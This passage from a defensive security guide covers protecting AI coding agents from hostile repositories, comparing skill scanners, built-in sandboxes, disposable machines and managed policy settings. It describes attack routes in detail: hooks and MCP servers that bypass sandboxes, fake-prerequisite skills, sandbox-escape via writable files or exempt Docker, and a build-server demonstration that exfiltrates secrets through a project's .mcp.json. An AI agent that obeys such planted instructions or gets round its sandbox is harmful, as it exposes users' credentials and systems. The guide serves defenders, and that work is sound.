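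2. If it finds any, it sends the model short excerpts around the matches. The model classifies the skill as safe, suspicious or malicious, and SkillGate can then block it, set it aside for a person, warn the user or let it through.

The researchers tested this on 1,500 real, harmless skills and 150 malicious ones that people had written for the benchmark. They also tested each stage's method on its own:

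| Method | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Skills sent to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 90.0% | 27.1% | 0 |
| Model reads every skill in full | 80.4% | 1.76% | 1,650 |
| SkillGate | 76.9% | 1.13% | 540 |

SkillGate sent the model 77% fewer tokens than a full reading of every file would require. It took about 0.8 seconds per file on average, and 2.2 seconds when it used the model. That is fast enough to run during installation.

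SkillGate missed about 35 of the 150 malicious skills. Fifteen matched no pattern and so never reached the model, and the model cleared about 20 that the patterns had caught. Real attackers may evade it more often, because the test assumed that they didn't know about SkillGate. The number of false alarms ranged from 7 to 24 across three runs.

In the same benchmark, detection and false-alarm rates depended heavily on the severity threshold. When the researchers counted findings of medium severity or above as alarms, the pattern-only version of Cisco's scanner caught 47.3% of malicious skills and flagged 17.4% of harmless ones. When they counted only findings of high severity or above, it caught 6.7% and flagged 1.3%. Anyone comparing scanners should check that the published rates use similar thresholds.

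### Why most alarms can be false

Malicious skills are rare in most collections, so even a fairly accurate scanner can raise far more false alarms than real ones. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. If a scanner caught 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would flag about 141 malicious skills and about 4,900 harmless ones. Both rates are assumptions, and the example treats all the other skills as harmless.

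The scanner flags about 141 of the 157 malicious skills and about 4,911 (5%) of the other 98,223. That makes about 5,050 alarms, of which 2.8% are real. A flagged skill is still about 17 times as likely to be malicious as one chosen at random, so an alarm is useful evidence of an attack but not proof.

If the false-alarm rate were 0.1% instead of 5%, the scanner would still catch 141 malicious skills but would wrongly flag only about 98 harmless ones, so 59% of its alarms would be real. At ten minutes per alarm, review time would fall from about 840 hours to 40. Improving the catch rate helps much less. If the scanner caught all 157 malicious skills but kept the 5% false-alarm rate, only 3.1% of its alarms would be real.

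| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (assumed) | 5% (assumed) | 141 | 4,911 | 2.8% |
| 90% (assumed) | 0.1% (assumed) | 141 | 98 | 59% |
| 76.9% (SkillGate's benchmark) | 1.13% (SkillGate's benchmark) | 121 | 1,110 | 9.8% |

In SkillGate's own test, 87.5% of alarms were real. The share falls to 9.8% in this example because only about one in 630 skills is malicious, compared with one in eleven in that test. SkillGate's error rates might also differ on other skills. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple text classifier and tested it on skills from sources that weren't in its training data. It caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones.

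The number of malicious skills is uncertain too. Yang, Ying and colleagues rechecked the 157 skills and confirmed only 95 as malicious. Using that count, the share of the first scanner's alarms that were real would drop from 2.8% to 1.7%. The original study may also have missed some malicious skills, which would raise the share.

In searches of real skills, the share of flagged skills confirmed as malicious has varied widely. *Do Not Mention This to the User* started with 4,287 suspicious skills and confirmed 3.7% of them. *MalSkills* (2026), which traced how operations in a skill's text and code fit together, flagged only 620 of 150,108 skills, and reviewers confirmed 400 of those, or 65%. The researchers don't know how many malicious skills their method missed, but it found 262 previously undisclosed ones in three registries that already used scanners.

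### Judging a skill with its repository

Many legitimate skills read a credential, install software or contact an outside service. A scanner that reads only the skill's folder can't check whether the surrounding project explains why the skill does this. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 by all five.

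The same team ran the repository check that left 15 of 2,887 flagged skills under suspicion. They gave a language model part of each project's README and up to three of its code files, and used it to assess whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project looked malicious. Two people separately reviewed 18 of the flagged repositories and considered all of them harmless. The automated check cost about one cent per skill.

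This is good evidence that scanning skills in isolation overstates how many are malicious, but weaker evidence that the other 2,872 were safe, because the model received only part of each project and the human check was small. An attacker can also copy a genuine project, as in the TrojanPony campaign, or add a malicious skill to a respected one. Repository context is useful for deciding which alarms to investigate first, but it isn't enough to show that a skill is safe.

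### What a clean result doesn't show

In the base-rate example, about one skill in 630 is malicious before the scan, compared with about one in 5,900 among the skills that the first scanner passes. The scanner still misses 16 malicious skills, and a developer who installs one gets no warning.

A skill may pass a scan because the harmful part isn't in it yet. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 asked the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. After removing duplicates, Yang, Ying and colleagues had only 193 skills left, so a few prolific attackers may account for many of the 607. In 92 of skill-vetter's 177 misses in their tests, the model recognised the malicious instruction but dismissed it because the skill contained no code to carry it out. A download can also change after the scan, as in AIR's test.

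A malicious program can also look ordinary, like the planted `git` in Datadog's test of Claude Code. Datadog Security Labs offers a search for powerful settings. The search may find a changed `PATH` without showing that the program it leads to is malicious. An empty result doesn't prove safety either, because a setting can refer to a file that the search doesn't cover.

Harmful behaviour can be spread over several files that each look reasonable. One script might read a credential for a legitimate purpose, while another sends a file to an outside server. SkillGate and *SkillScreen* (2026), another classifier, read only a skill's Markdown, so they can miss behaviour that exists only in its scripts. Detecting connections between files automatically is difficult. Kapner and colleagues tried a rule that looked for links between credentials and network access, and it raised six alerts, all false.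 One flagged a token counter as credential access, and the other five flagged ordinary uses of a key with the service that issued it.

A trial run can reveal behaviour that is hard to see in a skill's files, but only if the run triggers it. Some behaviour may appear only on a certain date or when a certain input or credential is present. Truong-Le and colleagues therefore warn that an uneventful test doesn't prove that a skill is harmless. If SkillSentry can't reach the suspected behaviour, it reports the test as unresolved, which is more useful than wrongly reporting the skill as clean.

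In tests by Li and colleagues, deliberately disguised skills also evaded scanners that marketplaces use.

### Where scanning helps most

A scanner is most dependable when it checks for something narrow, such as whether a pull request changes what the agent can run. That usually has a definite answer, whereas deciding whether a skill is malicious requires a judgement about intent. A change to what the agent can run deserves review even if it turns out to be harmless, so the rarity of attacks matters less than it does when a scanner labels skills as malicious.

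A short list of powerful settings covers much of the risk:

- **Commands that start automatically:** hooks, local MCP servers, helper commands, editor tasks and the setup commands of development containers.
- **Changes to the environment:** `PATH`, variables that affect how programs start, and addresses that redirect the agent's requests.
- **Advance approvals:** permission rules, server approvals and a skill's `allowed-tools` field.
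- **Outside code:** new plugins or marketplaces, and packages without a fixed version.

For Claude Code's shared settings, a reviewer can compare the important fields without opening the changed project in an agent. This example needs the `jq` program, and `pull-request` stands for the fetched branch:

```
fields='{hooks, env, permissions, statusLine, fileSuggestion,
  apiKeyHelper, enableAllProjectMcpServers, enabledMcpjsonServers,
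  enabledPlugins, extraKnownMarketplaces}
  | with_entries(select(.value != null))'

git show main:.claude/settings.json | jq -S "$fields" > /tmp/before.json
git show pull-request:.claude/settings.json | jq -S "$fields" > /tmp/after.json
diff /tmp/before.json /tmp/after.json
```

Someone who understands agent configuration should review any difference. The comparison includes the whole `permissions` block because removing a deny rule can matter as much as adding an allow rule. `.mcp.json` is usually short enough to compare in full. The team also needs to check the scripts that hooks and servers run.

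If a build server runs the check, it should use the version from the main branch, because a pull request could otherwise change the settings and disable the check at the same time. The job should treat the proposed files as data, have no access to secrets, and never start a coding agent in the proposed project. An error or a skipped file should count as a failed check.

A model-based scanner can provide a second check on instruction files and skills, where a list of settings is less useful. Its alarms can help a reviewer decide what to read first, but the reviewer should still read the files it doesn't flag. Before adopting a scanner, a team can run it on skills it has already reviewed and count the false alarms. If the scanner wrongly flags half of those skills, people will probably start to ignore it.

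An organisation can also scan all its existing repositories once to find settings that nobody has reviewed since they were added. If an agent may read untrusted instructions or its packages may change, Kapner and colleagues recommend fixing broad command permissions and unpinned packages before formatting problems.

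## Confining the agent with sandboxes and disposable machines

Reviewers and scanners sometimes miss a hostile file, so it also helps to limit what the file can do after it loads. A user can have the operating system restrict certain processes, or run the whole agent on a separate machine that holds nothing worth stealing. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all include a sandbox that relies on operating system restrictions. These sandboxes cover the shell commands that the model issues, but generally not the hooks and MCP servers that a project can start, so they protect against a hostile project less than many users probably expect.

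### What a sandbox enforces

A sandbox sets which folders a process can read, which it can change, and which network addresses it can contact. The operating system enforces these rules while the process runs, and any program the process starts inherits them, so a test script can't get around them by calling another program.

With a permission prompt, the harness or the user judges a command by its text before it runs, but a command such as `npm test` may do far more than its name suggests. A sandbox limits what the command can do, even if the model has obeyed a hostile instruction.

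Network rules and file rules depend on each other. Anthropic explains that without network rules, a compromised agent could send out SSH keys, and without file rules, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

On macOS, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all use Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, explains that Cursor instead builds its own Linux sandbox from two kernel features. On Windows, Codex has a native sandbox, while Cursor runs its Linux sandbox inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows. Claude Code's sandbox also needs WSL2, so on native Windows Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox.

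### The sandboxes in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone turns it on, for example with the `/sandbox` command. Sandboxed commands can write only to the project, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, but according to Anthropic they can by default read almost the whole computer, including credential files. The list of permitted network hosts starts empty, and each new host normally needs approval from the user or, in auto mode, from a second model.

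Three other defaults weaken the sandbox. If a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox. If a command fails inside it, the model can ask to run the command again outside. A trusted project's settings can also exempt commands from the sandbox. The following file, saved outside the project as `~/strict-sandbox.json`, closes these gaps and blocks two common credential folders:

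```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/.ssh", "~/.aws"]
    }
  }
}
```

The user then starts the agent with `claude --settings ~/strict-sandbox.json`. From version 2.1.285, Claude Code ignores project settings that would loosen the sandbox if `allowUnsandboxedCommands` is off in managed settings or in a file passed with `--settings`. Turning it off in the user's ordinary settings stops the retries, but project settings can still add exemptions.

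Codex turns its sandbox on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands can write to the project and temporary folders but have no network access. The project's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders are read-only. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that can also stop commands from reading files such as `.env`, where developers often keep passwords. If macOS can't enforce the chosen policy, Codex doesn't run the command, which is a safer default than Claude Code's.

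Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends Auto-review, a mode that runs shell commands in a sandbox where possible and has a second model judge other calls. The Run Everything mode uses no sandbox. By default, sandboxed commands can read files outside the project, including `~/.ssh`, and can contact a long list of package registries and code hosts. Version 3.23, released on 1 October 2026, added a stricter read setting called Workspace, which hides most of the computer from sandboxed commands on macOS and Linux.

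A project can also influence Cursor's sandbox. According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, a project's `.cursor/sandbox.json` overrides the user's own file and can turn the sandbox off with the value `insecure_none`. A team administrator's policy overrides both files. Reviewers should therefore read the project's file as carefully as a permission rule.

### Which processes the sandboxes cover

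The table shows whether each product's own sandbox confines a process. The entries for Codex reflect documentation and reports from mid-2026.

| Process | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands from the model | Yes, once turned on | Yes, by default | Usually in Auto-review, optional in Allowlist, never in Run Everything |
| The agent's own file tools | No, permission rules apply | Yes | No, approval settings apply |
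| Hooks | No | No, according to Vaughan | Outside the documented coverage |
| Local MCP servers | No | No, separate controls apply | No, in Utevsky's test of the command-line agent |
| Git commands that the harness runs at startup | No, in Manifold's tests | No, in Manifold's tests | No, in Manifold's tests |

Anthropic, the most explicit of the three vendors, states that hooks, local MCP servers and helper commands (such as the one that draws the status line) run with the user's full access. The evidence on Codex hooks is thinner. Vaughan (2026), in *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0*, reports that they run with the permissions of the Codex process. OpenAI requires users to review each hook but doesn't claim to sandbox it. Cursor describes its hooks as separate processes that run in any trusted project, and its sandbox covers only shell commands.

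Vendors have a practical reason for leaving MCP servers outside the sandbox. *Update README.md (#2564)*, an older change to the Codex manual, explains that these tools often need to connect to outside applications such as an issue tracker. This justifies giving a server the access it needs, but not letting an unknown developer's server read every file on the computer.

Other products also sandbox only some components. GitHub says that hooks from an organisation's policy in Copilot always run on the host, the user's real computer, even if the session is sandboxed. The sandbox in the Zed editor covers the agent's terminal and web-fetching tools, but not the editor itself, its extensions or its tasks.

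Users can check their own version with a harmless test. In an empty project, they turn on the sandbox and add a session-start hook that runs `touch ~/hook-probe`, which creates an empty file in the home folder. They then start a session and accept the trust prompt and any hook review. If the file appears, the hook could write outside the project. Users can delete the file and the hook afterwards.

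Anthropic's sandbox runtime, still in beta, covers the missing processes by applying the same operating-system limits to all of Claude Code, including hooks and MCP servers. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, the runtime blocks the network and almost all writes by default, so the user has to allow access to the project, Claude Code's own files and the network addresses it needs. A session that can write to Claude Code's own settings could add a hook that runs unsandboxed next time, so the configuration should deny writes to those settings. It should also deny reads of credential folders. If the runtime finds no settings file in the usual place, it starts with its defaults, so starting without an error doesn't prove that it loaded the user's rules.

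### One hostile command in four setups

Suppose the session-start hook in the `parcel-tracker` exercise runs a hostile command instead of printing the time limit. The command looks for credentials, changes files and contacts an attacker's server. The applicant opens the project in Claude Code and accepts the trust prompt, so the hook runs before the model does anything.

The container in this comparison is an ordinary development container with unrestricted network access. It holds the project, the applicant's SSH and cloud credentials, and the agent's login. The virtual machine holds only the project and a model API key with a low spending limit. It shares no folders with the laptop, and a firewall outside it allows connections only to the hosts the task needs.

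| Setup | What the command can read | What it can change | Where it can send data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop without a sandbox | Every file that the applicant can open, including keys, shell history and other projects | Every file that the applicant can edit, including shell startup files and the agent's settings | Any address that the laptop can reach, including internal systems |
| Laptop with Claude Code's built-in sandbox on | The same | The same | The same |
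| Development container with credentials mounted | The project, the mounted credentials and the agent's login | The container, the project and any other writable mount | Any address |
| Disposable virtual machine without secrets | The project and the limited model key | Anything in the machine, until the applicant deletes it | Only the permitted hosts |

The first two rows match because the harness runs the hook outside the built-in sandbox. The sandbox would have helped if a hostile instruction file had persuaded the model to issue the same command. The command could still have read the applicant's keys under the default settings, but it could have changed only the project and the temporary folder, and it would have needed approval to contact the outsider's server. The built-in sandbox is therefore useful against attacks that take the text route, but it offers almost no protection on the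 process route.

The container protects the applicant's other files but exposes the most valuable ones, the credentials. An attacker who steals a working cloud key can use it from anywhere, without the laptop. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything inside, including Codex's own credentials, and recommends that setup only for trusted repositories. Removing the credentials and adding a firewall would bring the container's protection much closer to the virtual machine's. Anthropic still rates the virtual machine as the stronger boundary because it has its own kernel, the core of the operating system, while a container normally shares the host's.

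Inside the virtual machine, the command can still delete the applicant's work, run up charges on the model key or send the project to a permitted host. These losses are limited, and the applicant can accept them before starting.

### Setting up a container or disposable machine

A project can supply its own container definition, usually in a folder called `.devcontainer`. Datadog Security Labs lists development-container settings among the places where a project can hide code. Some commands in the definition run inside the container, but `initializeCommand` runs on the host. The definition can also request access to folders on the host. Opening a stranger's project in its container may therefore run the stranger's command on the user's laptop before the container starts.

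It is safer to write the container definition yourself, or adapt one of the examples that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, and to keep it outside the project. It is also safer to leave out the Docker socket, which programs use to control Docker, because Anthropic warns that access to it effectively gives access to the host. Some editors automatically pass Git credentials or an SSH login into a container, so it helps to check from inside the container what a program there can use.

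For a stranger's project, a disposable virtual machine needs a little preparation:

1. **Start from a clean image.** Share no folders, clipboard or SSH login with the host. On a rented cloud machine, attach no account role, because programs on the machine may be able to request that role's credentials.
2. **Restrict the network from outside the machine.** A hostile program with administrator rights could remove a firewall that runs inside. Permit the model provider and the package registries that the project needs, and block the home or office network. Block the cloud provider's metadata address as well, because it can hand out credentials.
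3. **Create a key for this task only.** OpenAI warns that code written by an agent can read the key in its environment. OpenAI's hosted agents therefore use a restricted key that can only connect the environment, and the more powerful application key stays elsewhere.
4. **Install the agent and clone the project inside the machine.** Do not copy over your usual agent configuration, which may contain tokens or MCP servers with access to work systems.
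5. **Delete the machine and revoke the key afterwards.** If you pause the machine and use it again for another project, the first project's programs may still be running.

Ready-made products save some of this work. Docker Sandboxes runs each agent in a small virtual machine. According to Docker, its setup for Cursor keeps the login on the host, behind a proxy that handles sign-in. The sandbox loads the project's configuration but not the user's, and Cursor runs there without approval prompts. The project's files can therefore still influence the agent, but the sandbox limits what the agent can reach.

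Vendors also run agents on their own machines. Claude Code's cloud sessions use a virtual machine with restricted network access and keep the user's GitHub token outside it. Codex's cloud version provides secrets while it sets up the environment and removes them before the model starts work. Removing them protects the secrets from the model's commands, but a hostile package that runs code during installation might still read them. Cursor's cloud agents run most kinds of project hook, but not session-start hooks.

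### Files that carry effects out of the sandbox

A sandboxed agent usually has to write to the project, and other programs later use what it wrote. Pillar Security's *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reports that files written inside a sandbox may affect the host when trusted software outside the sandbox uses them. Cohen and colleagues list their findings in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI as fixed. For two findings in Google's Antigravity, they report only that Google considers the attacks difficult, so users should treat those as unfixed.

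The three built-in sandboxes are meant to prevent this by blocking writes to certain files inside the project. Claude Code protects its settings, skills and hooks, along with `.mcp.json`, editor settings and parts of Git's configuration. Users can't exempt individual paths. They can only turn off all file protection, and a project's own settings can't do that.

The protection doesn't cover everything an agent loads. Cursor leaves its rules and skills folders writable, so a hostile command could add instructions for a later session. Anthropic's list of protected files doesn't include `CLAUDE.md`, and OpenAI's doesn't include `AGENTS.md`. OpenAI also warns about scripts and build steps, because a developer or another tool may later run them outside the sandbox. Blocking all changes to these would be impractical, since making such changes is often the agent's job.

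It is therefore better to take a list of changes out of a disposable machine than to copy the whole folder. In these commands, `START_COMMIT` stands for the hash of the commit that the user originally cloned:

```
git add --all
git diff START_COMMIT > work.patch
```

The resulting file is plain text and doesn't include the contents of compiled programs. After copying it to the laptop, you can run `git apply --stat` followed by the file's path in a clean clone of the project. This lists the affected files without changing them. A hostile program could have altered the patch, so it needs the same review as a stranger's pull request before you apply it. That means reading it in a plain text viewer and checking for hidden characters, with particular attention to instruction files, package lists, build scripts and anything that runs during tests.

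### Harm that confinement doesn't prevent

Sabotage of the code, as in the Rules File Backdoor, is the hardest of these problems for a sandbox to prevent, because the agent needs permission to edit the project. If a developer merges and publishes the sabotaged code, it harms users who have never run a coding agent. Only a review of the finished code can catch the sabotage.

An agent can also misuse a credential that it needs for its task. If the task includes publishing a package, a hostile instruction can make the agent publish a bad version with the same token. Hiding the token helps only partly. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder and have its proxy insert the real value in requests to permitted hosts. A hostile command then can't read the token, but it can still make requests to those hosts with it.

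The remaining protection comes from the credential's limits. A token that covers one repository and expires the same day can do far less damage than a personal token for a whole account. If the agent only needs to read, the token should be read-only. A person can keep the most powerful credentials and carry out the final step, such as publishing or deploying, after reviewing the work.

An agent can also leak data through permitted network destinations. OpenAI points out that a domain rule doesn't establish that the destination is trustworthy. A rule that allows github.com, for example, allows every account on it, including an attacker's. Cursor's default allowlist includes GitHub, package registries and general cloud-storage services, all of which accept uploads. Claude Code's proxy normally checks only the hostname, not the encrypted contents.

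Teams can reduce this risk by letting the agent connect to fewer hosts. One option is an internal copy of the package registry that accepts downloads but no uploads. Another is to install dependencies first, with the network on and no secrets present, and then turn the network off while the agent works. If the model is hosted, its provider must stay reachable in either setup, and it receives the prompts and the files the agent reads. A sandbox therefore doesn't make it acceptable to give the agent code that an employer forbids staff to share with that provider.

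### Costs in set-up and convenience

A built-in sandbox can save time because the agent needs fewer approvals. Betts and colleagues, who developed Cursor's sandbox, report that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox prevents, but fewer prompts should also reduce approval fatigue. However, in Claude Code's auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt, so the user may not notice one that reads a credential file.

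Some ordinary tools don't work inside the sandbox. In Claude Code, Docker and most database clients fail, and on macOS, Git can't connect over SSH. The usual remedy is to exempt the tool, which then runs with the user's full access. A broad exemption can undo much of the protection. If Docker is exempt and the model can edit the file that specifies what Docker runs, a hostile instruction can lead the model to change that file and then run Docker outside the sandbox. Connecting to Git over HTTPS, or permitting one extra folder or host, often makes an exemption unnecessary.

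Containers and virtual machines take more work. Anthropic rates the set-up effort as minimal to low for its built-in sandbox, medium for a development container and high for a virtual machine. Betts and colleagues rejected virtual machines for Cursor's everyday sandbox on macOS because they start too slowly and use too much memory. Developers also lose their usual editor settings and saved logins, and may have to download dependencies again for each new machine.

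Most of this effort is in the initial setup, when a team prepares one clean image with its tools and firewall rules. The team can then copy that image for each unfamiliar project. People are much more likely to use a separate machine if creating it takes two minutes instead of an afternoon. The built-in sandbox with credential folders blocked is a reasonable compromise for everyday work on a reviewed project, but an unfamiliar project still needs a separate machine.

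## Turning automatic loading off

A team can also stop its agents from automatically loading a project's files. Most products have switches for this, but none has a single switch that covers everything a project can supply. How hard a switch is to override depends on who sets it.

### What each switch covers

Claude Code has separate switches for most kinds of project file. This table draws on Anthropic's current documentation:

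| What a project supplies | Switch | Who can set it | What still loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings files | `--setting-sources user` | Anyone, for one session | User and managed settings |
| MCP servers | `disabledMcpjsonServers` | Anyone, in any settings file | Servers that the list doesn't name |
| MCP servers | `managed-mcp.json` | Administrator | The servers in that file, and any others the administrator allows |
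| Hooks | `disableAllHooks` | Anyone, in any settings file | Managed hooks, unless managed policy sets the switch |
| Hooks | `allowManagedHooksOnly` | Administrator | Managed hooks, and those of plugins that the administrator forces on |
| Skills | `strictPluginOnlyCustomization` | Administrator | Bundled, managed and plugin skills |
| Load-time commands in skills | `disableSkillShellExecution` | Anyone, in any settings file | Commands in bundled and managed skills |
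| `AGENTS.md` | "Project instructions" option | User or administrator | `CLAUDE.md` |
| `CLAUDE.md` | `--bare` | Anyone, for one session | Skills in folders added with `--add-dir` |
| Plugins | `false` in `enabledPlugins` | Anyone, but a project can override the user's own file | Plugins that the entry doesn't name |
| Plugins | An empty `strictKnownMarketplaces` list | Administrator | Possibly plugins that are already installed |

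Some of these switches do more or less than a user might expect from their names. According to Anthropic, `disableAllHooks` also turns off custom commands for the status line and file suggestions, which is useful because a project can supply both. `disableBundledSkills` removes Claude Code's own skills but keeps the project's. `disabledMcpjsonServers` overrides every approval, but the user has to know a server's name in advance, so the setting can't protect against a server in a project nobody has read yet.

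`disableSkillShellExecution` makes Claude Code replace each dynamic context command, which would otherwise run when the skill loads, with a short notice. Datadog's test skill used such a command to upload a token before the model refused the skill. Datadog Security Labs recommend setting it in managed policy. The switch closes only the process route, because the model still reads the rest of the skill and may run a script that the skill mentions.

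At the start of many sessions, Claude Code also downloads the skills and plugins enabled for the user's claude.ai account. Setting `syncClaudeAiSkills` and `syncClaudeAiPlugins` to `false` stops this.

Other products rely more on the trust decision. In Codex, declining trust may leave AGENTS.md and the project's skills enabled. Administrators can restrict Codex hooks through `requirements.toml`. In Gemini CLI, declining trust disables even the user's own custom commands, according to Google.

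Restricted mode in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code turns off automatic loading of editor tasks. It limits only the editor and its extensions, so a separate coding agent in the same folder needs its own settings.

Cursor's command-line agent makes it easy to turn this protection off by accident. In a forum thread, *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)*, a user asked how to avoid the trust prompt for each new project. The reply suggested trusting a parent folder such as `~/dev` once, which covers every repository inside it. A stranger's repository cloned into that folder would also open as trusted, so unfamiliar projects belong outside it.

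### Why managed policy is stronger than a user's setting

In Claude Code, project settings override the user's own, so a project can turn back on something a developer has turned off. Anthropic gives the example of a plugin that a developer disables in `~/.claude/settings.json` but a project's shared settings enable. The project's setting applies, and the developer has to disable the plugin again in that project's `.claude/settings.local.json`.

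The same order of precedence should let a project set `disableSkillShellExecution` back to `false`. Anthropic promises only that no other file can override a `true` in managed settings. Without an administrator's help, a developer can put the switches in a file outside the project and pass it with `--settings`, which takes precedence over project files for that session.

Managed settings outrank all of these, including command-line options. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* lists a few exceptions, in which a stricter value from a lower level still applies. Some restrictions, such as `allowManagedHooksOnly`, work only in managed settings.

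On Linux, managed settings are also harder to tamper with because they are in `/etc/claude-code/`, where writing normally requires administrator rights. A hostile hook that runs as the developer can edit the developer's own settings but not the managed ones. This protection disappears if the agent runs as an administrator, as it often does inside a container.

Developers who administer their own computers can use the same mechanism. Utevsky recommends a local managed file that sets `enableAllProjectMcpServers` to `false` and either lists only trusted servers in `enabledMcpjsonServers` or leaves that list empty. The first setting should hold in interactive sessions, but the second may not, because Claude Code merges most lists across settings files and a project could probably add its own server's name, even to an empty managed list. Neither setting stops a headless run from loading the project's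 servers.

An organisation can deliver managed settings through Anthropic's web console, device-management software or a file on each computer. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores most of the settings in the others without warning. An administrator who sets one unrelated option in the console could therefore disable most of a policy file. Setting `managedSourcesBehavior` to `merge` in the highest-ranked source combines the sources, and the `/status` command shows which source Claude Code used.

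No single source reaches every session. Cloud sessions on Anthropic's machines can't read a file on the developer's laptop, so they need the console policy. Claude Code doesn't fetch that policy when `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` points somewhere other than Anthropic, so a local file is also useful on laptops. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, the console applies one policy to the whole organisation and can't deliver `managed-mcp.json`. On Windows, administrators should use the machine-wide registry key, because users can edit the per-user one.

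### A policy for two approved MCP servers

Suppose the `parcel-tracker` team needs an issue tracker, which is a remote MCP server, and a local server for its sample database. The team wants nothing else from projects. The administrator installs the database server outside any project and saves this as `/etc/claude-code/managed-mcp.json`:

```
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "issues": {
      "type": "http",
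      "url": "https://issues.example/mcp"
    },
    "parcel-db": {
      "command": "/opt/parcel-tools/bin/parcel-db",
      "args": ["--read-only"]
    }
  }
}
```

Anthropic says that with this file in place, users can't add other MCP servers, and servers from projects and plugins don't load. Users can read the file, so it shouldn't contain passwords or API keys.

The administrator then saves the rest of the policy beside it as `managed-settings.json`:

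```
{
  "strictPluginOnlyCustomization": true,
  "strictKnownMarketplaces": [],
  "allowManagedHooksOnly": true,
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true,
  "disableSkillShellExecution": true,
  "disableDirectMcpSkills": true,
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(./.env)"],
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  }
}
```

The first line blocks skills, subagents, hooks and MCP servers from project and user folders. It doesn't block plugins, so the second line blocks every marketplace, including Anthropic's. Anthropic doesn't promise that plugins already on a computer will stop loading, so the team should uninstall those first. `disableDirectMcpSkills` is included because an MCP server can now supply skills as well as tools, and Anthropic doesn't scan them.

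`allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` stops a project from approving commands in advance. It also disables developers' own "ask" and "deny" rules, according to *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, a set of policy templates from PromptArmor, which also designs such policies for customers. The administrator therefore has to add any important deny rules to the managed settings. The example in the templates blocks reads of the project's `.env` file.

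An allowlist would be more flexible than `managed-mcp.json`, because developers could still configure approved servers themselves, but it is also easier to get wrong. An allowlist entry can identify a server by name, but a project can call any server `parcel-db`. An entry can instead give the exact command, but Claude Code doesn't compare the server's environment variables, so a hostile project could keep the approved command and add a variable that changes what Node.js loads at startup. With `managed-mcp.json`, the administrator defines the whole server and the project's version never loads.

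Copilot has a similar weakness with names. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes a server's name as a convenience, "not a security control". The allowlists block any configuration that they can't verify, and a server must pass every layer of policy that applies to it. The allowlists cover Copilot's app, its command-line version and Visual Studio Code, but not other agents that a developer uses on the same computer.

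The example policy doesn't quite achieve "nothing else from projects". Once a developer trusts a folder, its `env` settings can still change `PATH` or the variables that affect how programs start. The policy gives the database server's full path for this reason, but the server may still inherit the other variables. A project's `apiKeyHelper` can also still run a command. Developers can keep these settings out by starting Claude Code this way:

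```
claude --setting-sources user
```

The team can put this in a small launcher, since few people will remember to type it. Neither policy file blocks `CLAUDE.md`, so it must be handled separately.

Before relying on the policy, the administrator should test it on one computer. `claude mcp list` should show only the two servers. An attempt to add a third should fail with a message that the enterprise configuration has exclusive control:

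```
claude mcp add --transport http test https://example.com/mcp
```

The administrator can check whether anything else loads by opening a harmless test project with its own server, skill and session-start hook. The administrator should repeat the test after upgrades, because Anthropic has more than once changed which servers the lists cover.

### Headless runs

In a headless run, nobody can answer a trust prompt, so the vendor has to choose whether the agent loads the project's configuration anyway, runs without it or stops.

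| Product | Headless run in an untrusted folder |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Loads the project's MCP servers without asking |
| Codex, since version 0.169.0 | Leaves project configuration and MCP servers off, unless the operator passes a flag to trust the folder |
| Gemini CLI, with folder trust enabled | Stops with an error, unless the operator bypasses the trust check |
| Cursor's command-line agent | Offers a `--trust` flag |

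Claude Code has the riskiest default of the first three. According to Anthropic's documentation, a session started with `-p`, the option for headless runs, can't show the approval prompt for a project's servers, so it loads them without approval. Sessions that another program starts through Anthropic's software development kit (SDK) do the same, as do most cloud sessions.

Other project settings may take effect too. Anthropic states that an interactive session does not run a project's `apiKeyHelper` command until the user accepts the trust prompt, but it does not say the same of headless runs. It does say that a headless run in an untrusted folder ignores plugin marketplaces that the project declares.

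Pull requests make this default dangerous. Many teams run an agent on a build server to review each pull request, and the job often checks out the contributor's version of the project. If that version contains a new `.mcp.json`, the build server runs a program the contributor chose, even if nobody has merged the change.

Utevsky demonstrated this in May 2026 as the build-server variant of TrustFall. The test used Anthropic's official GitHub action, `claude-code-action`, on a repository that Adversa controlled. The action starts Claude Code through the SDK, so no trust prompt appears. It also approved the project's MCP servers automatically, so the attack needed only `.mcp.json`, without the second settings file used on a workstation.

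Seconds after the job started, the server sent the build machine's environment variables, including a dummy secret the researchers had planted, to a collection page. On a real build server, those variables might hold deployment keys, signing certificates or cloud credentials, and a thief could use them to publish software in the team's name.

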